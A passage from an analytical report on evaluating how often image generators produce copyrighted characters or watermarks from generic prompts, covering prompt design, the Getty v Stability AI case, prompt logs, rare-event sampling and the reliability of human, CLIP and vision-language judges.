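One of the team's own experiments supports this. To test whether a filter could spot character requests from the text alone, they gave a language model 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary image prompts and asked whether each resembled a copyrighted character. It flagged 93.7% of the descriptions and 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. This suggests that a reader can usually tell, without seeing a picture, that such a description is about a protected character. The question was leading, and people might recognize fewer characters than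 a language model does, but the gap between the two rates is so large that these problems are unlikely to matter much.

Lists of 10, 20 and 50 curated keywords produced 14, 28 and about 30 characters, respectively. The longest lists were almost as effective as the character's name, but a request with 50 words about Mario's appearance is no longer generic, because it describes him in detail.

The way the keywords were chosen also makes them a poor sample of requests. The rankings don't use any generated images, but they favour words with close ties to the character's name, and the team then compared the rankings by how many characters each one produced. This is a sensible way to find a model's weak points, but a word that leads to many different plumbers would rank low and drop out.

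Selecting prompts by the pictures they produce, as Southen did in his early experiments with Midjourney, adds a second distortion. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts, each with a 10% chance of producing Mario, and makes ten pictures from each. The chance that a given prompt produces Mario four or more times is about 1.3%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 72%. The evaluator would probably end up with a prompt that seems to produce Mario at least 40% of the time but really does so 10% of the time. Making new pictures from the chosen prompt would correct this error. If some prompts do produce Mario more often than others, though, the new pictures would not correct for having selected the prompt by its results.

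Other researchers use the label even more loosely. *AMCR* gives "Plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders pants" as an example of a general prompt. The CopyCat project page gives the example of a user who requests a "gotham superhero" and may not want Batman, but Gotham is the fictional city where Batman lives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, more accurately call their descriptions "lure prompts" and assume that the user wants the picture to resemble a particular character.

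### One set of prompts for two kinds of user

The largest of these benchmarks has the same ambiguity in its design. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a July report from Sony AI, cover 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. They aimed for nine prompts for each, or 1,809 in all:

| Prompt type | Prompts per subject | Contains the name? |
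|---|---|---|
| Fixed template ("A depiction of…") | 1 | Yes |
| Template plus a description of up to 60 words | 2 | Yes |
| Up to 50 keywords | 2 | No |
| Description of about 30 words | 2 | No |
| Description of about 60 words | 2 | No |

Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, wrote everything except the fixed template. Two thirds of the prompts leave out the name. Hoag and colleagues first present these indirect prompts as examples of inadvertent use by people who are making everyday content and aren't seeking protected material. Later they write that the same prompts simulate attempts to get past safeguards.

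A user who wants any warrior princess should get an original one, and a refusal would be a failure of the system, but a user who is trying to get Wonder Woman past a filter should perhaps be refused. The benchmark's average occurrence rate for indirect prompts, about 27%, can't measure both accidents and successful evasion.

The prompts themselves fit the second reading better, at least for famous characters. One list of keywords for Wonder Woman includes "golden lasso", "tiara", "amazonian armor" and "star emblem", and nobody would type that list by accident. But a 30-word description of Daniel Craig mentions only a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and some stubble, which would fit many men. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their celebrity descriptions were rather generic. The same instruction and word limit produced both a near-unmistakable description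 and a generic one, so an evaluator can't tell how generic a prompt is from its type or length and has to measure it.

### Measuring how generic a prompt is

One way is to show people the prompt without any picture and ask them what they would expect to see. They then say whether they have a particular character in mind and, if so, which one. The result is a naming share:

*N*(*p*) = the largest number of people who name the same character / the number of people asked

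Each person should see only one prompt about a given character, because anyone who has just read a description of Mario's costume will think of him when they see "a plumber". If 60 out of 100 people name the character, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If none of them do, the true share of people who would name the character is probably below 3%.

The naming share alone would misclassify "video game plumber", which brings Mario to mind but could also describe other plumbers. Similarly, you may think of Coca-Cola when you ask a friend to bring "a cola" and still be content with another brand.

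The test therefore needs a second part, in which the evaluator shows the same people original pictures that fit the wording, such as a woman with a blowtorch drawn in the style of an old arcade game, and asks whether each would be an acceptable response to the prompt. For "video game plumber", perhaps 70 people in 100 would name Mario and 85 would accept the picture of the woman. For a full description of his costume, perhaps 95 would name him and hardly anyone would accept a plumber who looked different. These numbers are guesses, since no study covered here has run such a test, but they illustrate why a prompt shouldn't be excluded just because most people name the character. It is better to record the share of people who name the character for every prompt, and report how often the character appears in the generated images when that share is low, middle and high.

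A related approach is to count how many different pictures a prompt leaves room for. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, developed a suitable measure for the variety of a model's pictures. They generate many images from prompts that leave an attribute open, such as the shape of a cookie, and have a vision-language model record the attribute in each one. If *p_v* is the share of images with value *v*, and there are *k* possible values, the score is

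*Ĥ* = − Σ *p_v* log₂ *p_v* / log₂ *k*

A score of 0 means every image has the same value, and 1 means all the values are equally common. Rassin and colleagues found little variety in any of 12 models. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round.

To find out whether a prompt is generic, the evaluator should not calculate this score from the output of the generator under test. A model that draws Mario for every "video game plumber" would score close to 0, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the prompt allows only Mario, when the low variety is the fault the test is supposed to detect. The evaluator can instead ask people to describe several different pictures that would satisfy the prompt, then calculate the score from their answers.

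Take the colour of the plumber's hat, with red, blue, green and no hat as the possible values. If 70% of the answers have a red hat and 10% have each of the others, the score is

(0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32) / 2 ≈ 0.68

If the prompt specifies a red hat, the score drops to 0. The evaluator can repeat this for the clothes, the build and the face to see how much of the character the prompt already determines. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) provides a template for having people judge variety one attribute at a time, using 86 concept-attribute pairs.

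These tests cost money, and a benchmark may have thousands of prompts. A language model can do a first pass, as in the CopyCat experiment, but the question should be open, such as "What would you expect this picture to show?" The model can then answer "a plumber", whereas a question about copyrighted characters could lead it to name one. People could then check a random sample, along with any prompt that produces a character.

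### A ladder for one character

A series of increasingly specific prompts can show how much detail a user must give before a character appears, while a single prompt can show only whether it appears. The following series for Mario starts with a request for an ordinary plumber and ends with one that names him.

| Prompt | What the user has specified | What it means if Mario appears |
|---|---|---|
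| "A plumber" | The trade | He is the model's default plumber, and the user plainly didn't request him |
| "A cartoon plumber" | Trade and style | Still plainly unrequested |
| "A video game plumber" | Trade and medium | Unrequested, though the phrase is an indirect anchor for people as well as models |
| "A video game plumber with a moustache" | One of his features as well | Probably unrequested, but the moustache itself doesn't count as evidence |
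| "A plumber in a red cap and blue overalls" | His main clothes and colours | Borderline, and only features such as the M on his cap go beyond the request |
| A full description of his face, build and costume | Nearly everything visible | The model fulfilled a descriptive request |
| "Mario" | The character | The model can draw him |

Wang and colleagues give a good example of the sixth kind. Their prompt describes a cheerful, plump plumber with a thick black moustache, a red cap and shirt, blue overalls and brown boots, in front of mushroom-shaped houses. If a system produces Mario from this prompt, we learn whether its filters can detect an unnamed character, but not what happens to users who have no character in mind.

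Hits don't necessarily increase at each step. In the tests by Wang and colleagues in April 2024, Mario appeared in 95% of Midjourney's responses to such descriptions but only 9.6% of Stable Diffusion XL's. Yet Tom's Hardware had already got Mario from Stable Diffusion XL with just "video game plumber". The comparison is weak because the two tests had different judges and settings, and Tom's Hardware didn't report a rate. But a plausible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' published description of Mario never mentions video games, and the words "video game" may be more likely to produce him than a list of his clothes. Teotia and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary objects, where some attributes often appeared by default but rarely when the prompt requested them.

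An evaluator can separate the two influences with four prompts:

- "a plumber"
- "a video game plumber"
- "a plumber in a red cap and blue overalls"
- "a video game plumber in a red cap and blue overalls"

If Mario appears only when the prompt contains "video game", naming the medium is what triggers him, but if he appears only when the prompt describes his clothes, the model is mostly following the user's description. Adding one detail at a time, as Teotia and colleagues do, lets the evaluator trace a jump in how often he appears to a particular word. The evaluator should generate the same number of pictures for each prompt and reuse the same random seeds where the system allows it.

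An evaluator could also compare characters by recording the first step of the ladder at which each one appears in, say, a tenth of the pictures. Mario would probably reach that rate by the third step on many systems, while Boba Fett might not reach it until the prompt mentions a dented helmet and a jetpack. Unlike a single average, this measure would show which characters users are likely to get by accident.

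A few prompts that contradict the character's usual appearance are worth adding, such as "a video game plumber with a long beard and a yellow raincoat". If the picture still shows Mario's red cap, the model has followed its association with Mario instead of the prompt. One of Sony's prompts contradicts a character's appearance by mistake. Llama's 30-word description of Wonder Woman gives her golden hair, although her hair is usually black. A picture of her with black hair would be good evidence that the model had recognized the character and ignored part of the prompt.

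These near misses need careful wording. *InGuard* (2026), which trains a filter, includes harmless lookalikes of characters among its prompts. Its example for the Japanese cartoon character Doraemon is "a round blue robot animal without ears", but Doraemon is a round blue robot cat without ears. A model that draws him from this prompt has followed it correctly, yet an evaluator who used the prompt as a harmless control would count the picture as a failure.

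### Checking for names and other giveaways

The simplest check is to search every prompt for the character's name and aliases. The CopyCat team's instruction for descriptions forbids the name, but its instruction for keywords doesn't, so a keyword list for Mario could contain "Mario" unless somebody removes it. Hoag and colleagues had three language models suggest aliases for each subject, had language models check the suggestions, and reviewed the final list by hand. A program then searched the prompts for all the names. Whenever a prompt failed this check or certain others, Llama wrote a new one, and the team dropped the prompt after five failed attempts.

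A text search for character names has to match whole words, or it will find Thor in "author". Whole-word matching can still flag harmless prompts, because some names are also ordinary words. CopyCat's list includes Link, Goofy and Woody, so an automatic filter would remove a prompt about a woody hillside. A person should check these matches before any prompts are removed.

The search should also cover misspellings. When the CopyCat team changed one random letter in each name, Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters changed, it drew one. But in services that rewrite prompts, the language model may correct "Maroi" before the image model sees it. A user who types "Maroi" is still asking for Mario, so the prompt belongs with the named requests.

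The Wonder Woman keywords passed Sony's check because "golden lasso" is not one of her names. A second list should therefore cover things that belong to only one character or fictional world, such as places, titles, catchphrases, companions and special equipment. It would include "Gotham" and "protocol droid". It isn't always obvious which words belong on the list, since a lasso is an ordinary object but a golden lasso carried by an Amazon suggests Wonder Woman. The naming test can settle doubtful cases.

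Embedding distance is not a safe substitute for these lists. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Teoh et al., 2023) defines a prompt as unrelated to a protected topic if the embeddings of the prompt and the topic are far enough apart. Yet its examples of such prompts include "a superhero dressed as a bat" for Batman and, for a video game, a prompt containing "Breath of the wild", which is part of the game's title.

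### Writing the prompts before seeing any pictures

If a prompt's author starts from a protected character, no filter can fully remove that character from the prompt. When Llama is told to describe Wonder Woman without naming her, it chooses every word to describe her. A better approach is to have the prompts written by people who haven't seen the list of characters. The evaluator could give illustrators, game designers and shop owners a task, such as requesting a hero for a mobile game about home repairs, and ask them to type what they would normally type. If one of them writes "video game plumber", the prompt belongs in the test because it is something a user would normally type.

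The writers should not see generated pictures until they have finished, because people quickly learn which phrases produce striking results. The evaluator then checks the prompts for names and giveaways, runs the naming test, and finalizes and dates the list before generating the first image. Publishing the list, or leaving a copy with someone outside the project, lets others confirm later that nobody has added prompts that succeeded or removed ones that failed. If a prompt contains an alias that the checks missed, the evaluator should move it to the named requests and report the change instead of quietly deleting it.

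Rassin and colleagues' procedure has two more features worth copying. First, they checked that each of their 600 prompts mentioned the object and left its attributes open. Second, for each object they wrote three prompts with a common setting and three with an uncommon one, such as a cookie at Christmas and a cookie in a volcano crater. Nouns from the common prompts occurred about 30,700 times on average in the LAION data, compared with about 960 for the uncommon ones. A prompt such as "a plumber in a volcano crater" would help to show whether a generator produces Mario only in familiar scenes or whenever a prompt mentions a plumber.

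Searching for the most effective anchors is still useful, particularly for developers who need difficult cases for their filters. Those prompts should form a separate set with its own results. An evaluator who finds a new trigger halfway through a study can add it to that set, but the fixed list must not change.

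## Whether the test prompts resemble real use

A generic prompt such as "a plumber in a volcano crater" is a fair test of a model, but few users would type it, so a rate based on such prompts wouldn't tell us how often people get protected characters by accident. The English High Court dealt with the same difficulty in a case about watermarks, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

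Watermarks are easier to study than characters in one respect, because hardly anyone wants a watermark, so there is little doubt about what the user was hoping for. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, marks each picture on its website with a grey translucent banner showing its name until a customer pays. Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, was trained on many of these pictures and sometimes drew the banner, or the similar mark of Getty's other site, iStock, on new ones. One user got a Getty banner after asking only for a "photo of two girls hugging".

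By the end of the trial, Getty had abandoned its claims about copying during training and in the outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs and that the watermarks infringed its trade marks. Of these two remaining claims, only the trade mark claim depended on what users received.

### What Getty had to prove

Getty had to show that, more likely than not, at least one user in the UK had received a watermarked picture. It had to show this separately for each of the two brands and for each version of the model, because Stable Diffusion's developers had trained the versions on different data. Stability did not argue that watermarks were too rare to matter, so Getty never had to prove how often they appeared.

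A threshold of one user is low, and Getty's side had already made plenty of watermarked pictures in the UK. But both sides accepted that those pictures counted only if the prompts were representative of what real users type.

### Getty's prompts

Getty's expert witness, Professor Farid, tested seven versions of Stable Diffusion together with the company's solicitors. They used four kinds of prompt:

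- captions copied word for word from Getty's websites, such as a 63-word one about Barack Obama and François Hollande at the White House
- ChatGPT's rewordings of such captions
- new prompts in the style of a caption, such as one about the footballer Son Heung-min celebrating a win over Arsenal on a particular date
- short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", such as "Vector art spaceship", which a witness for Getty, Ms Varty, thought might produce watermarks

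The table counts the watermarked pictures from these tests that Getty relied on. "Other prompts" covers the last two kinds.

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 8 | None listed | 8 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| XL and 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for the older versions don't include the number of attempts. The two latest models, XL and 1.6, produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce one. Separate tests for one of the abandoned claims did produce four watermarked pictures, one of the actor Donald Glover from XL and three of a Brisbane stadium from 1.6. One of the stadium prompts included the words "Getty Images", which is equivalent to asking for a character by name.

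Ms Varty accepted that her only interest was in getting the models to generate watermarks, so she would not have dropped a prompt that produced them just because the picture was absurd or ugly. People who look for prompts that trigger characters usually work the same way.

Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the tests "a proof of existence", almost the same term that Marcus and Southen had used for their own results. He also called them an "adversarial attack", but did not mean this as a criticism. Farid agreed that his tests could not measure the probability of a watermark, which would have required many more pictures per prompt and an enormous range of users' prompts. Both experts thought that Getty's prompts probably made watermarks seem more common than they were. Farid accepted that a reasonable explanation for the many watermarks was that the models had learned from Getty's pictures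 and he was prompting them with Getty's captions.

### Stability's prompts

Stability responded by testing prompts that real people had written. It took 1,000 at random from DiffusionDB, a public log of prompts from 2022, and made four pictures from each prompt with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6. None of the 4,000 pictures per version had a watermark. It also tested the same versions on 525 prompts that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator, making about 2,100 pictures per version. None of these had a watermark either, except possibly one, which had two badly distorted marks in a corner.

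The DiffusionDB test can't show that the later models fixed the watermark problem, because version 1.4 did as well as they did. Stability conceded that the 1.x models had produced watermarks "to a non-trivial extent", and that there were plenty of examples among the billion or more pictures from versions 1.1 to 1.4, so the test missed a known problem. Someone measuring characters should therefore run the same prompts on an older system that is known to produce them. If they produce no characters there either, the sample of prompts is too small or contains the wrong ones.

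Brox accepted that the 1,000 prompts "likely under-estimate" how common watermarks are, because DiffusionDB may lean towards artists, and said that a million samples would have been better. So the experts expected Getty's tests to overestimate how often watermarks appear and Stability's to underestimate it. The two sets of tests still don't give a range for the true rate, because Getty's never produced a rate for the upper end. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, decided that she could not determine the probability of a watermark from any of the experiments.

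### Whether users copy captions

Getty argued that its captions were realistic prompts because people might paste them in to get a similar picture without paying. To support this, it searched 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own generator since the start of 2024 and found 690 in which at least five words matched a Getty caption.

Stability could compare this with its random sample of 10,000 prompts that users of XL and version 1.6 submitted on three days in March and April 2025. Getty had agreed to the sampling protocol and picked the dates. The comparison per 10,000 prompts was as follows.

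| Length of the match with a caption | Getty's generator | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words or more | 15 | 1 |
| 10 words or more | 8 | 0 |
| 15 words or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20 words or more | 3 | 0 |

The single match was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could have written without seeing a caption. Getty's figure was probably too low, because the 470,000 prompts were in all languages but the search covered only English ones. Getty's witness accepted that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently.

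The sample of 10,000 prompts, which Getty complained was too small, was large enough to show that Stable Diffusion's users copied captions less often than Getty's customers did. If the rates had been the same, the chance of finding at most one match would have been about 1 in 200,000. The difference for the longest matches is less certain, because a true rate of 3 per 10,000 would give a count of zero about 5% of the time.

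The judge therefore disregarded both the copied and the reworded captions. She also rejected the caption-style prompts because they followed Getty's house style, including a date format that is unusual in Britain, and there was no evidence that users write that way.

Any character benchmark can be checked the same way, by searching a log of real prompts for ones that resemble the test prompts. I expect many of the descriptions that language models wrote for CopyCat and Sony's benchmark would fail this check. They are up to 60 words long, while the most common prompts in DiffusionDB are about 6 to 12 tokens. Length alone doesn't show that they are unrealistic, though, because many users in DiffusionDB wrote prompts that reached or exceeded the service's limit of 75 tokens.

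### Watermarks that users reported

The most persuasive evidence came from users. Getty had collected 26 watermarked pictures from forums and from messages sent to the company. The full prompt was available for only eight, and none of those prompts contained either brand name. Getty could identify the model version for only six pictures. One of the six came from XL, but someone at Stability had made it more than a month before XL's first public release, so it did not count against the released model.

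These pictures led the judge to accept some of Getty's test prompts as realistic. She accepted the "vector art" prompts because a user had asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon capture equipment and received iStock marks. Her evidence for "news photo" was weaker. She had one user's picture of Donald Trump behind bars, made with a version that was not part of the case, and Farid's testimony that Midjourney users repeat stock phrases that give them the look they want. This was enough to infer that at least one person in the UK had typed those words and got a watermark, but not to estimate how many people had.

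| Version | Released | Getty mark reached a UK user? | iStock mark reached a UK user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.x | From November 2022 | Yes | No evidence |
| XL | Mid-2023 | No evidence | No evidence |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | No evidence | No evidence |

For XL and 1.6, the judge relied partly on the lack of complaints and of examples online. Stability's internal messages showed staff removing watermarked pictures from XL's training data before its release, and the complaints stopped afterwards. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit and found no examples from the released models, although people had made an estimated 12.59 billion pictures with all variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023. Getty replied that users throw spoilt pictures away. The judge largely agreed, but Getty still had the burden of proof.

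The lack of complaints is decent evidence that watermarks became rarer, because users of the same forums had complained about them in earlier versions. It is much weaker evidence about characters, because anyone can see that a "Getty Images" banner doesn't belong on a picture, but a user who doesn't recognize a Nintendo mushroom won't know to report it.

### Who was responsible for the watermarks

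The judge rejected Stability's argument that users control the model through their prompts and are responsible for what it produces. Farid had contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. A user of Stable Diffusion chooses the words but has no control over the training data, which led to the watermarks. Stability could have filtered out the marked pictures, and it was offering the model to the public as part of its business. The judge did not hold Stability liable for copies of the 1.x models downloaded from the pages of CompVis, the university research group behind the original design, because she found that Stability had not released them.

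Her reasoning depends partly on what the user was trying to get. She asked why consumers should consider themselves responsible for a watermark that appears "unprompted and apparently randomly", but accepted that they might if they had set out to produce it. A user who types "video game plumber" with no character in mind is in much the same position as the user with the two hugging girls, unlike one who types a full description of Mario. The ruling may not help the studios suing Midjourney, though, because it concerns what counts as using a trade mark in the course of business and doesn't bind an American copyright court.

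Getty's victory was small. The judge found infringement based on three example pictures. For some of the marks, infringement required a likelihood of confusion. She called the number of similar pictures that UK users had received "unknowable". Popple and Acton (2026) reported that in December 2025 she refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, but allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is itself an infringing copy. That question doesn't depend on how often watermarks appeared. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

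### From capability to incidence

Getty's tests and Stability's tests measured different parts of the same sum. Let *w_p* be the share of generic requests that use the prompt *p*, and *q_p* the probability that a picture made from it shows a protected character. The incidence in use among generic requests is then

*I* = Σ *w_p* *q_p*

A search for triggers finds prompts with a high *q_p* but does not measure *w_p*, and a trigger that nobody types adds nothing to the sum. A random sample of real prompts automatically accounts for both factors, because common prompts appear in it more often.

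The two approaches can be combined by searching for triggers and then looking up in a log how often people type them. The judge noted that Getty had not analysed how often real users write "news photo", although the phrase could have been counted in DiffusionDB, which was public. Suppose that "video game plumber" produces Mario in 80% of pictures and that 1 in 50,000 generic requests uses those words. The phrase then accounts for one unrequested Mario in every 62,500 generic requests. Adding up these rates for all known triggers gives a minimum for the incidence, since there will be other triggers that nobody has found.

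Developers can estimate the incidence much better than outsiders can. The closest things to rates in the judgment are remarks by Stability staff about models the company had not yet released. One wrote in July 2022 that a watermark appeared in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures, and another wrote in March 2023 that an early version of XL was producing a watermark "every other generation". These are casual impressions, but they come from people who were regularly looking at ordinary output.

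### Which prompt logs exist

The logs in the Getty case show what an evaluator might work with.

| Log | Size | Period | Who used the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 1.8 million different prompts, 14 million pictures | Around August 2022 | Early users on Stable Diffusion's Discord server |
| Getty's generator | 470,000 prompts | From the start of 2024 | Getty's customers |
| Stability's sample | 10,000 prompts | Three days in spring 2025 | Users of Stability's website and programming interface |
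| DreamStudio archive | Over 243 million pictures | Up to mid-2024 | Users of Stability's website |

DiffusionDB is the one that anybody can download. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) built it from public channels where people typed prompts to a bot that ran the first version of Stable Diffusion. Each picture comes with its prompt, its random seed, the time and a scrambled user name. An evaluator could look at the pictures these users received and directly measure incidence for that model and those people. To learn about a current model, the evaluator has to run the prompts again on that model.

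The log's biggest weakness is its age. Many of its users wrote prompts as lists of keywords separated by commas, a style that Wang, Montoya and colleagues warned was less common even among users of other generators at the time. Many services in late 2026 also let people ask for changes in conversation. A log of single prompts from 2022 contains no follow-up requests like NLeseul's, which asked for the plumber to look into the camera.

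The users in the log are also unusual. They had access before the public release, so the researchers assumed they were AI art enthusiasts who had used other generators. Popular phrases in their prompts include "highly detailed" and the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A shop owner who wants a mascot would probably write a plainer prompt, and plain prompts may be the most likely to produce a famous character the user did not ask for. 98.3% of the prompts are in English, and everyone on the server could see what others were requesting.

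A newer log from a different service isn't necessarily a better guide. Getty's customers and Stable Diffusion's users both entered prompts in 2024 and 2025, but one group copied captions about 15 times as often as the other. Ideally, the test prompts should come from the service being tested. If they can't, the evaluator should report results from two or more logs separately, to show how much the choice of log affects them.

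### Finding the generic requests in a log

Many logged prompts are no use for this purpose because they name a character or describe a landscape. The evaluator has to sort the prompts and should record how many are in each group, so that the final rate can be given as a share of either generic requests or all requests.

Software can find most of the names. Wang, Montoya and colleagues ran a program that tags the names of people, places and works. In a request for "baby yoda" on a loading screen for the game Grand Theft Auto 5, it tagged both the character and the game. But a prompt that contains a name may well be generic. For example, a request for a space pirate in the style of Greg Rutkowski names an artist but no character. It is safer to compare the tagged names with the same lists of names and giveaways that the evaluator uses to check test prompts than to discard every prompt that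 contains a name.

The next step is to find requests for some kind of figure. The same researchers also reduced each phrase to its main noun, so that "digital art" and "concept art" both came under "art". An evaluator could use that method to collect all the prompts whose main noun is "plumber", "princess", "robot" or "hero", and then put them through the naming test. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) has already used all 1.8 million prompts in the log to study how users portray men and women.

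A user's neighbouring prompts often give a clue to what they wanted, which a log doesn't record. If someone types "mario" and five minutes later tries "plumber with red cap, video game", the second prompt is probably another attempt to get Mario. If someone gets Mario from "video game plumber" and then adds "original character", they probably didn't want him. Stable Diffusion's users gave similar evidence about watermarks by listing "watermark" among the things the model should avoid. DiffusionDB includes user codes and times, so researchers can follow each user's prompts in order.

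They also help the evaluator choose what to count. The full log has nearly eight pictures for every distinct prompt, because people repeat prompts they like. If the evaluator samples pictures, the heaviest users dominate the result. Sampling distinct prompts gives a phrase that one person used once the same weight as one that hundreds of people used. Sampling users first, and then one request from each, measures how likely a typical user is to be affected. All three measures are legitimate, but they can give quite different numbers.

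### Rare events in very large numbers

A random sample of ordinary size will probably miss protected characters that appear at a tiny rate, even if a service that makes billions of pictures produces many of them. At a rate of one in a million, 12.59 billion pictures would include more than 12,000 with protected characters. The judge made a similar point about the 1.x models, saying that UK users of Stability's own services accounted for only a small fraction of all the pictures, but that this was still likely to be a very considerable number.

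Triggers make the problem worse because they concentrate the hits in a few prompts. In October 2022, one user told Getty about a prompt that put an iStock mark on well over half of the pictures. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 prompts on a service contains a phrase that triggers watermarks, and that half of the resulting pictures have one. The overall rate is then 1 in 4,000 pictures. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 61% chance of missing the phrase, and making four pictures from each prompt doesn't change that chance. At the same rate, the 170 million pictures that DreamStudio users had reportedly made by October 2022 would include about 42,500 with watermarks.

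One solution is a bigger sample, which was available in the Getty case. Stability's lawyers said that the 243 million pictures from DreamStudio would take 472 hours to transfer and be extremely expensive to store, and Getty did not pursue them. The judge later said that Getty could have analysed or sampled the pictures and had to accept the consequences of its choice. A random sample of 100,000 would have taken about 12 minutes to transfer at the same speed. If 1 in 4,000 pictures had a watermark, the sample would have included about 25 of them.

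Another is to sample the suspicious prompts more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Say that 0.5% of a log's prompts ask for plumbers, hedgehogs, superheroes and other figures that searches have linked to characters. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about five of them. The evaluator can instead take 500 from this group and 500 from the rest, and make one picture from each. If 20% of the first group's pictures show a character and none of the second group's do, the estimate for the whole log is

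0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. The zero is the weak point, because it stands for 99.5% of the log, and 500 clean pictures are compatible with a rate of several per thousand. Once the evaluator has measured the known triggers, most of the remaining effort should therefore go into the prompts that nobody suspects.

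## Deciding whether an image shows the character

A person or a program has to decide which of the generated pictures show a protected character, and mistakes at this stage can greatly distort the measured rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pictures shows a protected character, and the judge correctly flags 86% of those pictures but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 pictures, it would flag about 9 of the 10 that show a character and about 200 that don't. The measured rate would be about 20 times the true one.

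Researchers have used people, programs that calculate similarity, and vision-language models as judges.

### People

Human judges either name what they see in a picture or say whether it shows a particular character. Researchers also check the programs against human answers. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), which tests ways to stop models from drawing characters, relies on human judges. It argues that vision-language models report characters that aren't there, that distance measures miss some obvious characters, and that humans make the decision in court.

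That study's judges all knew every character and how each one looks in different poses. Judges like these will catch characters that ordinary viewers miss, such as Zatanna, a stage magician from DC Comics whom many people would describe as a woman in a top hat. But the results reflect what well-informed viewers recognize, which may be much more than the public would.

People also disagree with each other. For *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, six of the authors independently labelled 200 generated pictures, ten for each of 20 characters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

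κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Most pairs of authors scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so even collaborators on the same project often disagreed. Partial costumes and blends of two characters are likely causes, because each judge has to decide whether they count when answering a yes-or-no question.

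The other drawback is the time it takes. Sony's benchmark can produce up to 50,652 pictures (two for each of 1,809 prompts on each of 14 systems). If three people spent five seconds on each picture, they would need 211 hours in total.

### Similarity scores

A similarity program compares the picture's embedding with the embedding of a character's name or of a reference picture and returns a score, usually the cosine similarity. Many researchers use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP is more sensitive than the copy detectors to what a picture shows, so it is more likely to connect a picture of Mario on a bicycle with the word "Mario".

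The evaluator then has to choose a threshold. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, compare half-finished pictures with a library of forbidden concepts and intervene if any CLIP score exceeds 0.19. When they varied the threshold in tests on nudity, only values from 0.18 to 0.20 worked relatively well.

Their results also show how hard it is to convert a CLIP score into a recognition rate. They used CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, to measure how closely images matched prompts for a forbidden subject, and they measured how often the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini still recognized that subject. For characters, one safeguard lowered the CLIP score only from 23.9 to 20.4, but GPT-4o-mini's yes answers fell from 84% to 41%. For artists' styles, two safeguards had similar CLIP scores, 18.3 and 18.8, but their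 rates of yes answers were 14% and 47%. GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too, but a gap that large suggests that the average CLIP score is a poor guide to what viewers would recognize.

Partial copies are particularly hard to detect. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCID* that detectors mostly depend on overall similarity, while real infringement often involves only some attributes of a picture. A detector might give a low score to Mario's face on a man in a business suit and a high score to an original plumber in red and blue. The encoder may also not recognize an obscure character's name, in which case only a reference picture can help. Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity in their CLIP encoder can cause their safeguard to miss indirect requests or suppress harmless features.

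### Vision-language models

A vision-language model outputs text, so it can name the character as well as detect it. It works on new poses and settings, but it tends to produce too many false positives.

In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 pictures, 200 for each of five characters. They made the lookalikes among them by giving a generator a description of the character while steering it away from the character's name. Ten people who knew the characters voted on whether the figure in each of 50 ambiguous pictures resembled the target.

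The table shows how well Claude 3.5 did without labelled examples. Precision is the share of its yes answers that were correct, and recall is the share of images showing the character for which it answered yes.

| Character | Pictures that show the character | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 100% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 100% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| Superman | 53% | 55% | 100% |
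| Mario | 64% | 64% | 100% |

Claude's precision almost equals the share of pictures that show the character. A judge that answered yes to every picture would have precision equal to that share and perfect recall, so Claude's perfect recall doesn't show that it can recognize the character.

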